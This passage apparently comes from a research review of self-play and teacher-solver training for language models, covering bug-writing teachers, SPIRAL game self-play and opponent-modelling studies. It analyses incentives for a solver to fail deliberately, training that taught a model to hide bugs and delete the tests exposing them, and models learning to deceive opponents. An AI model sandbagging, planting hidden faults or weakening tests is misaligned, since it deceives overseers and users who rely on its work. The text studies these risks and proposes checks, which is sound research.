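With the 1 − s reward, the total is 1 for every solve rate above zero, so the network gains nothing by failing deliberately or, once it has succeeded at all, by getting better. With the peaked reward, a network that could repair every bug would get a total of 1 for doing so and 1.5 for failing half the time.

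The strength of this incentive depends on how the teacher's and solver's rewards are weighted. If the total counted each of eight repair attempts in full and the teacher's reward once, always succeeding would earn 8 and failing half the time would earn only 5. Under the reward that Wei and colleagues used, the teacher's reward plus the solver's average is 0.2s for any solve rate s above zero, so honest repair earns slightly more.

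In practice these systems don't add the rewards. R-Zero uses the peaked formula but has two separate networks. Choi and colleagues use a single network and reward intermediate difficulty, but they compare each repair only with other attempts at the same bug. If two of four attempts succeed, the update makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. The teacher's reward affects only the text that created the bug. The resulting update favours bugs that are moderately hard for the solver and has no term for making the solver worse at repairing them.

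Separate rewards therefore weaken the incentive but don't isolate the two roles. Both roles update the same weights, so training in one can accidentally damage the other. Also, when every attempt at a bug fails, comparing the attempts shows no difference, so nothing discourages the failure.

There seems to be no published report of a solver failing on purpose to help its teacher role. This is only mildly reassuring, because solve rates don't distinguish deliberate failures from honest ones. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) offers a distant parallel. It examined whether language-model sellers learn to keep prices high together. Agents trained by policy gradient, the family of methods used here, never learned to collude. In a simplified version without the language model, agents using a different learning rule did. Some policy-gradient agents in that version could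 sustain collusion once the researchers had set it up, so agents that fail to discover a profitable arrangement may still keep one.

### Does sabotage carry over?

The instructions in Self-play SWE-RL tell the model to hide its bugs, delete the tests that would expose them and leave no hint of what it has done. The model that learned to do this well is also the finished model. Good repairs don't show whether it has the same habit in other work, such as when someone asks for a new feature.

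Some evidence suggests that training in one role affects the other. When Wei and colleagues trained the model only to write bugs, it got worse at fixing real issues. Jiang and colleagues claim that sharing weights helps in optimisation problems, where practice at writing valid formulations should help the solver write them too. But both cases concern ability, and a model can become worse at repairs without becoming more inclined to sabotage them.

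However, the model that practised both roles got better at repairing real software, which would be surprising if it had started planting bugs indiscriminately. Its prompt also explains that the bugs will help train a bug-fixing system, so the model may learn to cause damage only when given such a reason. Still, benchmark scores can't settle the question, because a repair counts as correct if it passes the tests, and this model has practised making changes that tests miss. A better check would be to give ordinary programming work to this model and to one trained only on repairs, then have reviewers look for hidden faults and weakened tests.

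Developers can also keep the skill out of the final model by training the teacher and solver as separate networks. Bailey and colleagues used separate weights for their theorem-writer and solver, and *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) trains a separate solver on correctness alone. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains the two networks in turn and returns only the solver, discarding the teacher and whatever it learned about causing failure. This approach requires training a second network, but it needn't make the solver worse. Choi and colleagues report that the gains from their method hold with shared or separate weights.

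A teacher that doesn't learn is simpler still. In the function-repair experiments, a solver that practised on bugs from a frozen model, with some reference bugs mixed in, reached an average of 27.9%. Ordinary self-play reached 29.1%, so training the teacher added little until it also had a reward for realism. Another option is to train the teacher to write valid bugs without rewarding it for the solver's failures. In Self-play SWE-RL this barely reduced performance, and it removes the direct incentive to learn where another model is weak.

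## SPIRAL: language models playing games against themselves

A bug-writing teacher finishes its work before the solver starts, so the solver never has to respond to another agent's moves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reintroduced an opponent by training language models to play simple games against themselves. They then tested the models on maths and science questions unrelated to the games, and average scores rose by up to 10.5 points. It is less clear how much of the gain depends on having an opponent, and there is little evidence that the models got better at reading one.

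### Three games, one model

The model plays three games in text:

- Tic-tac-toe, where both players see everything.
- Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card and can't see the other's.
- Simple Negotiation, where two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each of them values differently.

One network plays both sides, and a prompt specifies which player it is. It writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, each side gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

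Training makes a move more likely if the game went better than expected, so it needs an estimate of what to expect. An average over both players won't do. In a zero-sum game that average is always zero, so the player who moves first would get credit just for moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, b, for each role in each game. After a game with result R:

new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R

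advantage = R − new b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second −0.4. Subtracting each player's own average gives a win an advantage of about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so training reinforces the second player's win more strongly. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

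### Results on reasoning tests

The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in maths. The models in the imitation column learned to copy winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
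| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for the smallest model held up over three training runs. But the large gains all come from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and poker, probably because it often failed to give a legal move. Some of its improvement may have come from learning to finish a line of reasoning and state an answer, which other kinds of reinforcement learning also teach. The two models in the table that started with more training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 2 points for a third such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but the eight scores they list average only 1 point higher.

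The games still helped after ordinary maths training, which is a better sign that they teach something more. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 46.0, and playing the games afterwards added about 2 points.

### Does the opponent have to adapt?

To test this, the researchers trained the same model on poker against fixed opponents. It averaged 33.4 on the benchmarks after training against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 29.6 after training against Mistral-Small-3, both below its starting score of 34.0. Self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4.

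Liu and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent lets the model find a trick and stop learning, citing the rise in that model's win rate against Gemini from 0% to 62.5%. But a rising win rate doesn't show that a player is relying on tricks, because the self-play model also came to win about two-thirds of its games against a related Gemini model.

A simpler explanation is that the fixed opponent was too strong at first. If a model loses every game, its running average reward falls to −1 and its advantage becomes zero, so it has nothing to learn from. In self-play it wins about half its games throughout. A useful control would be a series of frozen opponents, each chosen so that the student wins about half the time. Without this control, the experiment shows only that a model learns little from a badly matched opponent, not that the opponent has to adapt.

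The comparison with imitation has a different problem, because the two methods differ in how the model learns as well as in whom it plays. Doubling the number of games to copy, to 52,000, didn't help, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain self-play's lead. But imitation did much better in a later study. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to copy Qwen3-32B's play, including its written reasoning, in the same three games, and tested it on a different set of 13 benchmarks.

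| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation, three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation, then self-play on the same games | 62.5 |
| Imitation, problems that aren't games | 60.8 |
| Imitation, new games with the reasoning removed | 28.8 |

Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model's reasoning, and it hardly mattered whether that reasoning was about games. Self-play added 1.9 points. Training on the three games did not improve another model, Mistral-Nemo, which scored 43.1 before training, 42.7 after imitation on the games and 42.9 after self-play. Imitation on the other problems raised its score to 53.7.

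### A teacher that writes the games

Li and colleagues also tried to widen the range of games, much as an environment teacher widens the range of levels. One language model describes a new game and another writes the code, inside a template that fixes how the game gives rewards and hides information. A model from a different family then independently codes the game from the same description. Li and colleagues discard the game if the two versions ever produce different winners. This data gate let through 26 new games.

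Imitation on the larger collection raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 62.5, and self-play took it to 64.9. In a separate test with a fixed amount of training data, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Variety therefore helped, as it did in hide-and-seek.

The larger collection needed a different way to estimate the expected result, because the model played each version of a game too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. The new estimate combines other recent results from the same game and role with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. With SPIRAL's averages, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points.

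GameSmith doesn't choose games to suit the student, so as a teacher it is closer to domain randomization than to a regret-based method. An obvious next step would be to choose games by learnability. The learnability score would have to measure something other than wins, because a model that plays itself wins about half its games however easy they are.

### Which skills carry over

Kuhn poker shows the difference between calculating and reading an opponent. Each player puts in one chip, and a bet adds one more. A player who holds a jack and faces a bet only needs arithmetic, because the jack loses to both other cards. Calling loses 2 chips and folding loses 1.

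A queen is harder, because the opponent might have a king or might be bluffing with a jack. If the opponent always bets with a king and bets with a jack with probability q, the chance that a bet is a bluff is q/(1 + q). The expected result of calling is then:

2 × q/(1 + q) − 2 × 1/(1 + q) = 2(q − 1)/(1 + q)

This beats the −1 from folding when q is above 1/3, so the right move depends on how often this opponent bluffs. But in self-play the opponent is always the same network, so the model only has to learn a good reply to its own bluffing rate.

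Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions into three patterns, to find out what carries over from the games to maths. The figures below come from late in training.

| Pattern | Poker | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a pattern | 35% | 45% |

The patterns became more common in the games during training, while the average maths score rose from 31.2 to 39.6. This suggests a link, but similar rates of the patterns in poker and maths don't show that one caused the other. Working through cases is a standard way to do maths, and a model might do more of it after any successful training.

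The evidence is weakest for reading an opponent, which appears only as a kind of pattern recognition. In the poker example, the model's output mentions that the opponent held a king in earlier rounds and won, and raises the possibility that the opponent has strong cards again or bluffs a lot. In the maths example, the output uses the fact that three consecutive whole numbers add up to a multiple of three. Only the poker example involves another player, so labelling both as pattern recognition doesn't show whether reading opponents helps with maths.

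Training on one game at a time gives more direct evidence. Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, tic-tac-toe to 41.3 and negotiation to 40.0. Tic-tac-toe alone produced a gain of about 7 points, compared with 10.5 from all three games together. Since tic-tac-toe has no hidden information or bluffing, much of the transfer doesn't depend on either.

*Stratagem* (2026) raises the related objection that a reward for winning reinforces every habit that helps the model win, including ones that are useless outside the game. The paper's method gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general enough to use elsewhere.

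### Did the models learn to read opponents?

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of practice against an opponent with hidden information when they tested their models on an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of games, the model trained on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%, and the model trained on negotiation, where the opponent has hidden information, won 82.8%. An ordinary instruction-following version of the model won 75.5% with no game training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from general competence, and practice against an opponent with hidden information seems to have added little.

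Winning is also a poor measure of whether a player understands its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured the two separately in a simplified hide-and-seek, where each player picks one of two options and the seeker wins by matching the hider. The models played against programs with known rules, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions with the program's true probabilities.

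They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy good moves. It then played 50-round matches against an opponent that models how the other player learns. As seeker, its average score was −13.5 before training and 2.3 afterwards. As hider, it still lost slightly more often than it won, but its score improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Its predictions about its opponent stayed poor. In a small test of six matches, their mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.131, which is still worse than the 0.052 it would have got by guessing 50% every time.

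Training the model directly on the opponent's probabilities worked better. With a description of the opponent's type and settings, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. When Xie and colleagues removed the description in a later test, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the description out of half the training examples undid some of that increase, though not against every opponent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. It chose the best action 67% of the time from the history alone and 96% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed.

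These models learned from programs and recorded games, so the results don't settle what self-play teaches. No published study seems to have tested models for opponent modelling or deception before and after training like SPIRAL's.

Other studies found such behaviour in models whose weights didn't change. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models in long poker sessions built up written descriptions of their opponents and used them to deceive, but only if they could keep notes between hands. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated written lessons on deception from its own games. Both results suggest that memory of a particular opponent matters, but SPIRAL's training gives the model little reason to use such memory.

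In one comparison of bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026), models with explicit permission to deceive lied more but won less often, 66% of the time compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception. A test of game-trained models should therefore count lies separately from wins.

### Games against self-set tasks

Environment teachers raise the question of whether a model learns more from playing itself or from tasks that a proposer writes. *Agent0* lists results for both approaches on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks before training. SPIRAL, which uses self-play, raised the average to 47.0. Of the two methods that use a proposer, Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and R-Zero 49.1. On three tests of general reasoning, all three methods scored within a point of each other.

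This can't settle the matter, because nothing indicates that the methods had equal compute, and R-Zero practised on maths while the others practised on code or games. Three of the SPIRAL scores also match, to the decimal, those that Liu and colleagues published for their poker-only model, so they were probably copied from a weaker version of SPIRAL. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same SPIRAL scores, so it is a poor check on the first set.

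No matched comparison seems to have been published. A good one would start each arm from the same model and give it the same number of GPU-hours, counting the time spent on tasks that a data gate rejects. It would also keep the subject matter the same, with three arms:

1. The model plays a set of games against itself.
2. A proposer writes single-player problems from the same games, such as a board with one winning move or a poker hand against an opponent with a stated bluffing rate. A program checks the answers.
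3. The model plays frozen opponents, chosen so that it wins about half the time.

Each arm of the experiment would need several runs on at least one base model and one instruction-tuned model. The researchers would give every trained model the same reasoning tests, then have it play unfamiliar opponents that follow known rules, as in *Beyond Successful Play*. They would record each model's predictions and score, and change the opponent's strategy halfway through to measure how quickly the model detected the change. They would also train a new adversary against each model.

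If the self-play and proposer arms tied on reasoning but self-play did better against unfamiliar opponents, the argument for training against opponents would be that it teaches social skills. If frozen opponents worked as well as self-play, the benefit would come from having an opponent of the right strength, which a teacher could select.

### Where opponents are hard to replace

Opponents are most worth keeping when the difficulty of the task comes from them. In a negotiation, the other side has private preferences, reacts to each offer and may be bluffing about its limits. A proposer could write a bargaining problem with fixed replies, but it would have to supply a second player to test whether the student can respond to someone who changes tactics.

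SPIRAL gives some support for this. With eight resources instead of five, the self-play model lost more negotiations against Gemini-2.0-Flash than it won, but it won 31.0% of them, compared with 8.7% for the model that had copied expert games.

SPIRAL's reward left out much of what makes a good negotiator, because it scores each negotiation as a win for one side and a loss for the other. A trade worth 5 to the model and 8 to its partner makes both better off, but under this scoring the model could lose the game by making it. Training for real negotiations would need a reward for the value of the deal, and partners with different aims and habits.

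Security has the same feature in a purely hostile form. A defender can practise on known attacks, but a capable attacker looks for new ones and adapts when the defence improves. A teacher could generate new attacks between episodes, much as the bug-writers do. But to practise detecting and answering an attack in progress, the defender needs an attacker that acts during the episode, and preferably several kinds of attacker.
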